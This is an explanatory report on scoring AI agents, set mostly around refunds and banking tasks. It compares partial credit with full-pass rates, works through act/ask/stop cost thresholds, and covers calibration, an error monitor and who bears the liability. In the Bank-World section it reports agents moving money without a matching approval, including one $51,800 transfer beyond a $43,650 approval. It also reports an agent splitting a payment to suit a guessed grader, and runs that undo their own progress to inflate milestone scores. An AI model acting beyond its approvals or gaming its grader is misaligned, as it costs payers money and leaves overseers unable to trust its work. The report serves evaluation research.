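Agent A gets one value wrong in each of 50 refunds, while Agent B's 50 wrong values are all in ten refunds. Their average scores are the same, but if one wrong value makes a refund useless, Agent B completes almost twice as many refunds as Agent A.

### How far the full-pass rate can be from the average

To find the general limits, let *m* be the number of arguments per task, *q* the average share of values that are right, and *F* the full-pass rate. A failed task has at least one wrong value and at most *m*, so it loses between 1/*m* and all of its score. Failed tasks are a share 1 − *F* of the total, so the average loss lies between these limits:

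(1 − *F*)/*m* ≤ 1 − *q* ≤ 1 − *F*

Solving for *F* gives:

1 − *m*(1 − *q*) ≤ *F* ≤ *q*

With five arguments per task and an average score of 90%, the full-pass rate can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how the errors are spread across tasks. If errors are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An agent that averages one or more mistakes per task may have no full passes at all. For tasks with 40 arguments, this is possible at any average score of 97.5% or lower.

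A higher average guarantees more completed tasks only when the better-scoring agent's lower bound exceeds the other agent's average, which means its error rate must be less than 1/*m* of the other's. With five arguments per task, an agent would need to score above 98% to guarantee that it completes more tasks than one that scores 90%.

### How benchmarks score a run

The basic tests of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) compare the model's call with an answer key that lists the accepted values for each argument. A call counts as correct only if the function name and every argument match, and there is no partial credit. A correct value counts as wrong if the key omits it. Because each argument has its own list, the key can also accept wrong combinations. For a refund of 50 dollars, a key that accepts 50 or 5000 as the amount and "dollars" or "cents" as the unit also accepts 5,000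 dollars.

τ-bench scores the result instead of the call. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and in some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer a required fact. This lets the agent take any route to the right result. But the final database doesn't always show the order of events, so a payment made before a manager approved it can look the same as one made afterwards.

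*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) runs tasks on copies of office software such as Slack and Google Calendar, and compares snapshots from before and after each task. Each task has a list of expected changes, and any change not on the list fails the task. An agent that issued the right refund but also deleted the customer's address would fail.

Partial credit usually comes from a weighted checklist, which divides a task into requirements and scores each one. If check *i* has weight *wᵢ* and score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, the task's score is

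(*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *wₙsₙ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₙ*)

In the lamp refund, a shop might give the amount and the destination account a weight of 2 each and the other three arguments a weight of 1 each. A refund to a stranger's account would then score 5/7, or 71%. Giving the account a larger weight would lower that score, but not to zero as long as the other arguments have any weight.

### Higher averages with fewer completed tasks

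Real agents rank differently when the scoring changes. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 362 office tasks in which earlier work was half finished, out of date or contradictory. It scored them on weighted partial credit and on strict accuracy, the share of tasks that passed every required check. GPT-5.3-Codex ranked first on partial credit but fourth on strict accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth on partial credit and first on strict accuracy.

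The partial-credit average combines the full-pass rate with the average score on failed tasks, *a*:

*q* = *F* + (1 − *F*) × *a*

Solving for *a* shows how close each model's failures came to passing. These are the four models with the highest strict accuracy:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Partial credit | Average score on failed tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 0.787 | 0.61 |
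| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 0.747 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 0.808 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 0.824 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.3-Codex got its lead in partial credit from tasks it failed. The contrast is sharpest on tasks that required repairing something out of date, where it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on partial credit (0.68 versus 0.50) but passed fewer tasks (13.0% versus 29.3%).

In one such task, the agent has to retire an outdated to-do item, create the correct one and put a matching meeting in the calendar. Agents often did only part of this, and no model passed more than 17% of tasks of this type. An agent that adds the new item but leaves the old one earns most of the credit, yet a colleague who opens the list finds two conflicting instructions.

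The overall ranking is less certain than the contrast on repairs. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differ by about 17 tasks in strict accuracy, and Lai and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so a second run could change the order.

A similar mismatch appears in Pysklo and colleagues' results, though. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash had nearly equal partial scores, 74.9 and 73.8, but Grok passed 52% of tasks and Gemini 67%. Weighting may explain part of the mismatch, since tasks with more requirements count for more in the partial score but not in the pass rate.

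*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. When both models could take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%, a difference of only about six tasks).

### Fifty banking tasks, eight attempts each

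*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is the closest match to the refund problem among recent benchmarks. It has 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as reconciling returns, paying off loans and dividing assets among partners. In half of the tasks, the agent gets all its instructions at the start. In the other half, a simulated bank manager supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions along the way. Four recent models attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts.

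Each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1 for the requirements it meets, but failing any mandatory requirement sets the reward to 0. A full pass requires a reward of exactly 1. The last column gives pass^8, here the share of tasks on which all eight attempts passed.

| Tasks | Model | Mean reward | Full passes | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 32% |
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0% |
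| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 24% |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 4% |
| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 8% |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 36.5% | 4% |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 42.5% | 20% |
| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 0% |

On the single-turn tasks, Gemini had seven fewer full passes than Opus but a higher mean reward, because 28 of its 200 attempts earned partial credit, compared with only 4 of Opus's. Gemini's 28 averaged about 0.9 each. Opus passed six of the 25 tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini didn't pass any task all eight times.

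Average scores can also hide how consistent a model is. In the multi-turn results, Sol and Grok have almost the same mean reward, and Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, compared with Sol's 14. But Sol passed five tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok didn't do so on any, so a bank could more easily decide which tasks to give Sol.

With 25 tasks in each half, most of the differences between models are uncertain. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Rupawalla found clear support only for Sol's single-turn lead over Grok and Opus in mean reward and over Grok in full passes. Sol also graded the requirements that needed judgement, including in its own attempts. When Opus graded the same attempts, the two judges agreed on full passes about 98% of the time. Under Opus's grading, Gemini overtook Opus in multi-turn mean reward, leading by 0.005, but Opus kept its lead in full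 passes.

### A correct total in the wrong shares

In one task, the agent divides a partnership's assets among Ava, Ben and Cora, who own 40%, 35% and 25%. The assets are $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities that the partners have already received, and an unpaid debt of $275 that now belongs to Ava. Each partner should get a share of the full $59,275, minus what they already hold. For Ava, who has $7,000 of the securities, the cash payment is

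0.40 × $59,275 − $7,000 − $275 = $16,435

Gemini in all eight attempts and Grok in seven left the $275 out of the calculation. Their payments still added up to exactly $40,000:

| Partner | Right payment | Payment made | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | $16,435.00 | $16,600.00 | +$165.00 |
| Ben | $13,546.25 | $13,450.00 | −$96.25 |
| Cora | $10,018.75 | $9,950.00 | −$68.75 |
| Total | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 | $0.00 |

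A check on the total would have passed all fifteen attempts, even though all three payments were wrong. The agents had the correct value for every asset, so a checklist that gave credit for finding the facts would also have scored them too highly. Opus and Sol made the right payments in all eight of their attempts.

In other failures, agents acted without permission. On nine multi-turn tasks, Rupawalla compared the actions agents took with the approvals they had. Gemini acted without a matching approval in 17 of 64 attempts, Sol in 13 of 63 and Opus in 11 of 61. Grok never did so in 67 attempts, although it completed fewer multi-turn tasks than Opus or Sol.

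In one of these attempts, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800, although the existing approval covered only $43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for approval and then transferred the same amount. If the manager had approved the early transfer afterwards, both attempts could have ended with identical balances. A benchmark has to check whether approval came before the transfer to tell them apart.

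Agents also stopped too early. In 574 of the 800 single-turn attempts, the agent reached an acceptable main decision, but in 173 of those it did not complete the required actions. A test that graded only the decision would have counted all 574 as successes.

### Credit for progress that the agent undid

Some scoring systems give credit for milestones as the agent reaches them. These scores are misleading when an agent later reverses its own work. Suppose the lamp agent books a courier to collect the broken lamp and then cancels the booking by mistake. If the scorer still counts the booking, the agent gets credit for a collection that won't happen.

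In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) measured how much such a scorer can overstate progress, using 18 tasks in a small simulated database. For each task, they took an honest run that had completed part of the work and had a language model construct a second run that went further but then undid the extra steps. They kept a pair only if both runs ended with the same goals met and the agent responsible for meeting the same ones, so any difference in score was unearned.

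In matching pairs of runs for 15 tasks, a scorer that kept the highest progress reached at any point gave the second run 0.252 more on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, the runs undid some of the honest run's progress. By definition, the scorer ignores such losses, so it did not lower the score in any of the 14 cases. Two language-model judges detected the loss in 10 and 12 of them.

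Scoring only the final state avoids the problem by definition. Yang and colleagues instructed the model to look for such runs, so the 0.252 measures how far someone can raise a milestone score on purpose, not how often agents undo their work in ordinary use.

A benchmark for payments needs the final state to check whether the customer has the money, and the log of calls to check whether the agent had permission when it sent the money.

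### Correct lines in incorrect tax returns

A tax return that is nearly right is still wrong. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple US federal returns and compared the main lines with the right answers. The best of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81.2% of the lines right but only 32.4% of the returns. By the formula above, the returns it got wrong still had about 72% of their lines right.

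Many errors were small. Claude Opus 4 used the percentage brackets to calculate a tax of $2,789 on a taxable income of $26,000. The official instructions require a lookup table for incomes under $100,000, and the table gives $2,792. When Bock and colleagues accepted any line within $5 of the right value, Gemini's share of correct returns rose to 52.0%. Those extra returns are accurate enough for a rough refund estimate, but the tax authority expects the exact amount.

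The lines of a tax return also depend on each other, so one early mistake can make many later lines wrong. The share of correct lines can therefore suggest that the model made more separate mistakes than it did, but it still greatly overstates how many returns someone could file.

Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better on a different test, DAPLab's *TaxLab*. It has 55 scenarios for the 2025 tax year, in which the agent fills in a return and has to ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 91.9%, on the fields an accountant had picked for checking, but Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with all of those fields right, 64.0%.

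DAPLab also reports how often each model got the final outcome on the main form right. Fable again did best, at 81.8%. No model got all the checked fields right in more than 64.0% of returns, so at least 17.8% of Fable's returns had the right outcome but a wrong field. As with the three partners, checking only the final outcome would have missed these errors.

### What partial credit is good for

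The best argument for partial credit comes from tasks that agents almost never complete. The tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints. Pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing and one that completes nearly everything but skips a final check. No model in the comparison completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person over 163 minutes, so a pass rate can't show which model came closest on them. The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%.

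Developers need that information to improve an agent. If it always finds the right order but often enters the wrong amount, they can't tell from a pass rate of zero which step to fix. Pass/fail scoring can also give very different failures the same score. In one *Bank-World* task, nearly every attempt replaced a review note and lost an important statement from it. In five attempts, Opus also overpaid two suppliers by a total of $21,320. All of these attempts failed, but a bank would care much more about the overpayments.

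Partial credit can reveal changes that a pass rate misses. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compared agents' runs with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions for a certain kind of work. In 879 pairs, both runs failed. The checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

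These figures are so close that ordinary variation between runs might explain many of the changes. The checklist still seems to measure something real, because it matched people's preferences between two runs 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a judge that gave each run a single overall score.

A partial score can also be more precise for the same number of tasks. Suppose a shop tests an agent that gets 90% of arguments right, with independent errors, and wants to estimate that 90%. With five arguments per task, recording only full passes requires about 1.25 times as many tasks as counting correct values for the same precision. With 40 arguments per task, it requires 15 times as many, because only about 1.5% of the tasks pass.

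This extra precision applies only to the accuracy per argument, not to the share of refunds that will be completely right, because that share also depends on whether errors tend to fall in the same refunds.

Partial credit can also be less sensitive than the pass rate. Pysklo and colleagues tested whether agents did better with documentation for the relevant software. The pass rate rose by 7.0 points, with a probability close to 100% that the documentation helped. The partial score rose by only 2.4 points, with a 73% probability of a real improvement. A team that looked only at partial credit could easily have decided that the documentation wasn't worth including.

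### Mandatory checks as a compromise

Some benchmarks keep partial credit but make certain checks mandatory. If any mandatory check fails, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of all checks that passed. In the lamp refund, the five arguments would be mandatory, but a polite message to the customer would not. An agent that got all five arguments right but wrote a curt message might score 0.9, while one that paid a stranger would score zero even if its message was polite.

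Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) uses this rule for written answers to 193 questions, mostly about corporate tax. The questions have an average of 23.6 checks each, and about 40% of the checks, such as naming the law that applies, are mandatory. On one public question about state tax credits, 12 of 18 models scored zero, 11 of them because they failed the same mandatory check. Claude Fable 5.1 missed two less important details and scored 91%.

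Even with this rule, the average score was well above the share of answers that passed every check:

| Model | Average score | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.1% | 45.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.1% | 39.9% |

Which column is more useful depends on how well the tax experts chose the mandatory checks. The average is a fair measure if those checks cover everything a client can't do without, because an answer that lacks only a supporting citation is still worth paying for. If the experts missed something essential, the average gives credit to answers that could mislead the client. Vals AI reports both figures, so readers can decide which to use.

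The order of models can still differ between the two columns. Grok 4.6's average score was about two points higher than Kimi K3's, but Kimi had slightly more fully correct answers, 33.7% against 33.2%. Gemini and Opus changed places in *Bank-World* as well, even though it also sets the reward to zero when a mandatory check fails.

A mandatory check can also fail to distinguish minor errors from serious ones. In one *Bank-World* task, Sol paid off a truck loan with the right amount, $33,953.34, in all eight attempts. But in five of them the manager had approved a payment of $33,973.81, and Sol didn't ask for a new approval. Those five attempts scored zero because of the $20.47 difference. The attempt in which Gemini sent $8,150 more than it had permission to send also scored zero. A bank may want to forbid both errors, but it would not consider them equally serious.

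For a payment, nearly every argument should be mandatory, so the score is almost pass/fail. Partial credit is more useful for tasks with many optional parts, such as a research memo.

### When the answer key is wrong

Strict scoring amplifies mistakes in the answer key just as it does the agent's mistakes. If 1% of the values in a key are wrong, independently of each other, a perfect agent fails about a third of tasks with 40 arguments. With partial credit, it would lose only one point in a hundred. The faulty τ-bench tasks that Rabanser and colleagues excluded show that this problem occurs in practice.

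An answer key can also be correct but too narrow. In an early version of a *Bank-World* task, the bank owed a customer $204. Gemini considered paying this as one credit but split it into $121 and $83 because it guessed that the grader would look for two deposits. Either method would have been fine for the customer, but a benchmark that compared the agent's calls with one expected sequence would have rejected one of them. Tax returns have a milder version of this problem because the rounding rules occasionally allow more than one correct value, as Bock and colleagues note.

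Comparing final states removes many of these false failures, but someone still has to specify which states are acceptable. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, a coding agent first wrote tests for each task, and then two people independently completed the task to check the instructions and the scoring. Several strong agents also attempted it, partly to reveal valid solutions the task's author hadn't thought of. When reviewers found that the scoring penalised harmless formatting differences, they loosened the check, tightened the instructions or removed the task.

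A task that every agent fails deserves this kind of attention, because a wrong answer key would also make every agent fail. On one *Bank-World* task, all 32 attempts by the four models scored zero because they failed a check on how much a borrower could still draw to pay suppliers. Rupawalla traced one of the failures and found that the agent had read how much the borrower had already drawn but left it out of the calculation, so at least in that attempt the mistake was the agent's.

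## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

A full-pass rate counts every failure equally, while expected cost weights each failure by the damage it does. Expected cost can also help an agent decide, before a call runs, whether to go ahead, ask somebody or do nothing.

Let *p* be the probability that the call is right, *G* the gain from a right call, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *c* the cost of asking. If doing nothing counts as zero, the three options are worth:

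- acting: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- asking: *G* − *c*, if the answer settles the matter
- stopping: 0

Acting beats stopping when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). Acting beats asking when (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) < *c*. The left side of the second condition is the value of asking, because a question has a probability of 1 − *p* of turning a loss of *L* into a gain of *G*.

Suppose a customer returns a $2,000 sofa instead of a $50 lamp. Having the agent issue the refund saves the shop $5 of staff time, sending it to a stranger loses $2,000, and asking a colleague costs $1. The agent should act rather than stop only if *p* is above 2,000/2,005, or 99.75%, and act rather than ask only if *p* is above 1 − 1/2,005, or 99.95%. With the same *G* and *c*, smaller losses give much lower thresholds:

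| What goes wrong | *L* | Act rather than stop above | Act rather than ask above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gets 50 cents for the lamp, and a second call fixes it | $2 | 28.6% | 85.7% |
| The $50 for the lamp goes to a stranger | $50 | 90.9% | 98.2% |
| The $2,000 for the sofa goes to a stranger | $2,000 | 99.75% | 99.95% |

With an agent that gets 99% of sofa refunds right, the shop would lose an average of $15.05 per refund if the agent always acted and gain $4 if it always asked. Stopping is best only when nobody can answer or asking costs more than the refund saves.

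An answer doesn't always remove the doubt, because a customer can mistype an account number too. If the agent would otherwise stop, a question about the sofa is worth asking only if the answer raises *p* to at least (*L* + *c*)/(*G* + *L*), or 99.80%.

### A probability for the whole call

The rule requires a calibrated probability. For example, 99% of the calls given a probability of 99% should be right. The probability must also be that every argument in the call is right. If a call has five arguments and their errors are independent, a 99.95% probability for the call allows about one error in 10,000 arguments.

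*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a single response from the model's chance of answering a query correctly across the different responses it might give. That chance can help a shop decide which requests to give the agent. Before a payment, the shop needs the confidence in the specific call about to run.

Verifying such high probabilities takes many calls. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in 2,000 calls above the sofa threshold are wrong, the shop would need about 6,000 of them in a row without an error.

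### Estimating whether a call is right

Using the model's token probabilities to estimate whether a call is correct takes the least compute. The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole call. Another method is to sample the same call several times and measure how far the versions agree. The harness can also prompt the model to assess whether its call is correct.

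Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared these methods on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, using eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They left out malformed calls, which never run. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for a mixture of four kinds of task:

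| Estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0.76 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.72 |
| The model's own check of its call | 0.68 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 |

Drawing ten extra samples gave no advantage over using the probability of a single call, although sampling works well for ordinary questions. Sampling did somewhat better when Ye and colleagues compared the parsed calls instead of their exact text, so that calls with the same arguments in a different order counted as the same.

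Counting only the tokens that carry meaning, which presumably excludes most brackets and quotation marks, hardly changed how the single-call method ranked calls but improved its calibration. Better calibration is useful because the rule compares *p* with a fixed threshold.

A score with an AUROC of 0.76 helps with lamp refunds but hardly at all with sofa refunds. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time, its scores are perfectly calibrated, and the scores of right and wrong calls follow two bell curves of equal width. About 86% of lamp refunds would then clear the 98.2% threshold, and asking about the rest would raise the average gain per refund from $4.45 to $4.56. Only about 0.6% of sofa refunds would clear the 99.95% threshold, so the shop might as well have the agent always ask. Larger models may produce better scores, but only much better scores would change this.

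A model can state its confidence as a percentage, which requires no access to token probabilities, but the percentage can be badly calibrated. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, differed from its accuracy by an average of 11 points on trivia questions and 50 points on questions designed around common misconceptions. Neither test involved tool calls, but a shop could not assume that a stated 99% is equally reliable for refunds and address changes.

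A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its output is right. Training one for refunds requires access to those activations and a set of calls that people have marked right or wrong. Most commercial models don't give users that access, so the provider would have to build the probe. Ye and colleagues did not include probes in their comparison, so their results don't show whether a probe would do better on tool calls.

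All these methods can miss a value that was already wrong when it entered the conversation, because the model can still be confident about it. For example, an agent that has looked up the wrong lamp will probably copy its price with high confidence in every sample. An estimate of whether the whole call is correct therefore has to include the probability that its inputs were right.

### A monitor that mostly reduced the number of answers

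Any monitor that stops some of an agent's work will reduce the number of wrong answers, even if it chooses at random. A useful monitor also lowers the risk, which is the share of the remaining answers that are wrong. A fair test therefore measures risk together with coverage, the share of tasks the agent still answers.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* applies this test to the simple monitor that missed nearly all of Gurram's injected errors. The monitor stopped a run after the second tool or schema error, or when the final answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it stopped 33.5% of runs, and the share of all tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

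Most of that drop came from answering fewer tasks. Stopping a random 33.5% of runs would have left 66.5% of the wrong answers, or 37.1% of all tasks, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right runs to stop. For the three open models, the answers that got through were wrong more often than before:

| Model | Coverage with monitor | Risk without monitor | Risk with monitor (calculated) |
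|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.5% | 55.8% | 49.4% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 86.7% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.0% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.7% | 55.3% | 70.1% |

These figures use the unreliable word-matching rule, and the monitor looked worse under the strict validator. On the 475 GPT-4o-mini tasks that the validator could score, the monitor stopped 186 runs. Without the monitor, the agent had got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, but 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong ones. Some of the shortfall is chance variation between separate runs, but there is no sign that the monitor could identify wrong answers.

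Under the word-matching rule, 85% of the runs stopped for repeated errors would have ended wrong, compared with 24% of those stopped for an unsupported number. The number check often flagged list numbering or parts of dates as invented values. But the model made so many repeated errors mainly because the harness did not show it the schemas. In a replay with the schemas visible, the repeated-error rule stopped only 2.7% of runs.

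The monitor takes only about 7 microseconds per run. But under the expected-cost rule, each correct refund it blocks costs the shop *G*, or *c* if an employee has to review the refund.

### Whether agents ask when a value is missing

An agent has the clearest reason to ask when a value is missing, because no amount of confidence in the text of the call can supply it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five pieces of information in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the information only if the question was about one of these gaps.

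These are the results for the database tasks, where a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Share of gaps resolved | Share of questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
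| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. Trinh and colleagues deliberately kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing, and one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Agents would probably fail less often on everyday requests.

Asking everything at the start would not have helped much. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the task description and could not explore the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. In the refund example, the agent can't know it needs to ask which lamp broke until it looks up the orders and finds two.

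Newer models also rarely ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-using agents with simulated users who left some requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of those cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents on mobile phones often failed to recognise that they needed to ask a question but phrased their questions well, so wording doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

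Guesses can also look like competence in a benchmark. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs by four models on ambiguous requests to select an item on a website. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two readings of the request were still plausible. It got a clarifying answer before choosing in only three. A full-pass rate counts all 78 as successes, but if choosing the wrong item would have had serious consequences, the expected-cost rule would have called for a question in many of the 69.

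One remedy is to have code decide when to ask the user. *System 1 agents* (2026) describes a design that shows the user a fixed prompt whenever a required argument is missing or uncertain. The prompt contains the argument's name and the first 120 characters of its schema description. This is simple and predictable, but a shortened description can mislead users as well as models.

### What too many questions cost

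An agent that asked about each of the five refund arguments separately would spend $5 on questions, which is all the shop gains from automating the refund. Agents also ask many unnecessary questions. Of the 609 they asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% about one the user had already stated, and 23% about nothing relevant. At $1 per question, they would have spent about $4 for every question about an omitted requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements may still have been worth asking as a check before an important action.

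Even a good question can get a wrong answer. In the same test, 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and cases with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Real users may be more reliable about what they want, but they can also misremember details such as a price.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) distinguishes missing information that makes a task fail from missing information the agent can do without. On tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates alone don't show which model used questions best, because asking about information the agent can do without incurs *c* with no benefit.

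Trinh and colleagues penalise excessive questions with a score called Ask-F1. If *R* is the share of gaps the agent resolves and *P* is the share of its questions that are relevant, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%.

This is a reasonable way to compare agents when the stakes are unknown, but it weights missed gaps and wasted questions equally, whatever a mistake costs. By the expected-cost rule, preventing one misdirected sofa refund is worth 2,005 questions at $1 each, while preventing one for a lamp is worth 55. So an agent that asks constantly could be the right choice for sofa refunds but far too expensive for lamp refunds.

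Users can also change how often an agent asks. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. A shop could, for example, require a review only for refunds above a certain amount.

### Estimating the loss

A call can go wrong in several ways, so *L* is an average weighted by how likely each one is. If 95% of wrong refunds cost $2 to correct and 5% send $2,000 to a stranger, *L* is $101.90, $100 of which comes from the rare case. The shop therefore needs to know how often the worst mistakes happen, and a short trial may not include any.

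Leaving the estimate to the model is risky. The models that Tang and colleagues tested almost always recognised a dangerous action when given a short abstract description, but only 60% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, when given the full record of a run. It is safer for the shop to set *L* in code, based on the tool, the amount and whether the payment can be reversed.

### Who bears the loss

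A wrong payment always costs some person or company money, because an AI system has no legal personhood in the United States and courts can't make it pay damages, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains. In the lamp case, the shop runs the agent, so it would normally have to absorb the loss or try to recover it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said businesses that use agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

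If a consumer's own agent pays the wrong amount, the consumer will often bear the loss. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) sets out the rules by type of payment:

- For electronic transfers from a consumer's account, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the payment if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent went beyond what they intended.
- For credit cards, an agent with apparent authority can make a valid payment. But consumers can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.
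- For business payments and wire transfers, the customer is generally bound if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith.

The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that under Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026, customers are liable even if an agent misreads their instructions, except where consumer-protection law overrides the terms. The bank also accepts no duty to check whether an agent's instructions are valid. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America has restricted agents while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

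It is much less clear when a customer can recover the money from the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

The expected-cost rule can give different answers for a provider and its customer, because the company that sets an agent's threshold may not be the one that pays for its mistakes. Suppose a misdirected $2,000 payment costs the customer the full amount but costs the provider only $50 in support and lost business. If each gains $5 from a correct payment, the provider does better by acting than by stopping when the payment is more than 91% likely to be correct, while the customer needs at least 99.75%.

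## Training models to get the whole call right

If the sofa refund needs a call that is more than 99.95% likely to be right, the most direct remedy is to train the model to make fewer mistakes. That requires deciding what counts as a mistake, which is the subject of much of the research on training tool calls.

### Why imitation undervalues the decisive tokens

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model example calls and adjust its weights to make each next token of the example more likely. The training minimises an average over all *N* tokens:

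loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token | the request and the tokens before it)

Suppose the refund call is 60 tokens long and one of them decides the amount. If the model gives the right amount a probability of 50% and each of the other 59 tokens 99.9%, the geometric average per token is 98.8%, but the whole call is right only 47% of the time.

The average overstates the problem a little, because each token's effect on the weight update is roughly proportional to how far its probability falls short of 100%. In this example, the amount would account for most of the update. But real examples also contain reasoning and messages to the customer, whose exact wording no model can predict, and those tokens affect the update too. The loss penalizes a wrong digit in an account number no more than "sorry" in place of "apologies".

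Training by imitation can also penalise a correct call. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* that a call with its arguments in a different order from the example's does the same thing but doesn't match the example token by token.

Developers can give some tokens more weight in the training loss. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a simple version that gives boilerplate a weight of at most one half and reasoning the rest. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sorts tokens into groups, such as answers, citations and prose, and balances the loss between them. A developer could do the same for amounts and account numbers, which a program can easily find in a structured call.

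### Scoring the call instead of copying it

Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several calls for the same request, a program or another model scores each one, and the training compares each score *rᵢ* with the others:

advantage of call *i* = (*rᵢ* − group average) / group standard deviation

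Training then raises the probability of calls with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

The reward can be graded or binary. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, use a graded reward that adds points for each correct part. For a request that needs one call with *m* arguments, it is

graded reward = *f* + 6 × (*n* + *k* + *v*)/(*m* + 2) − 3

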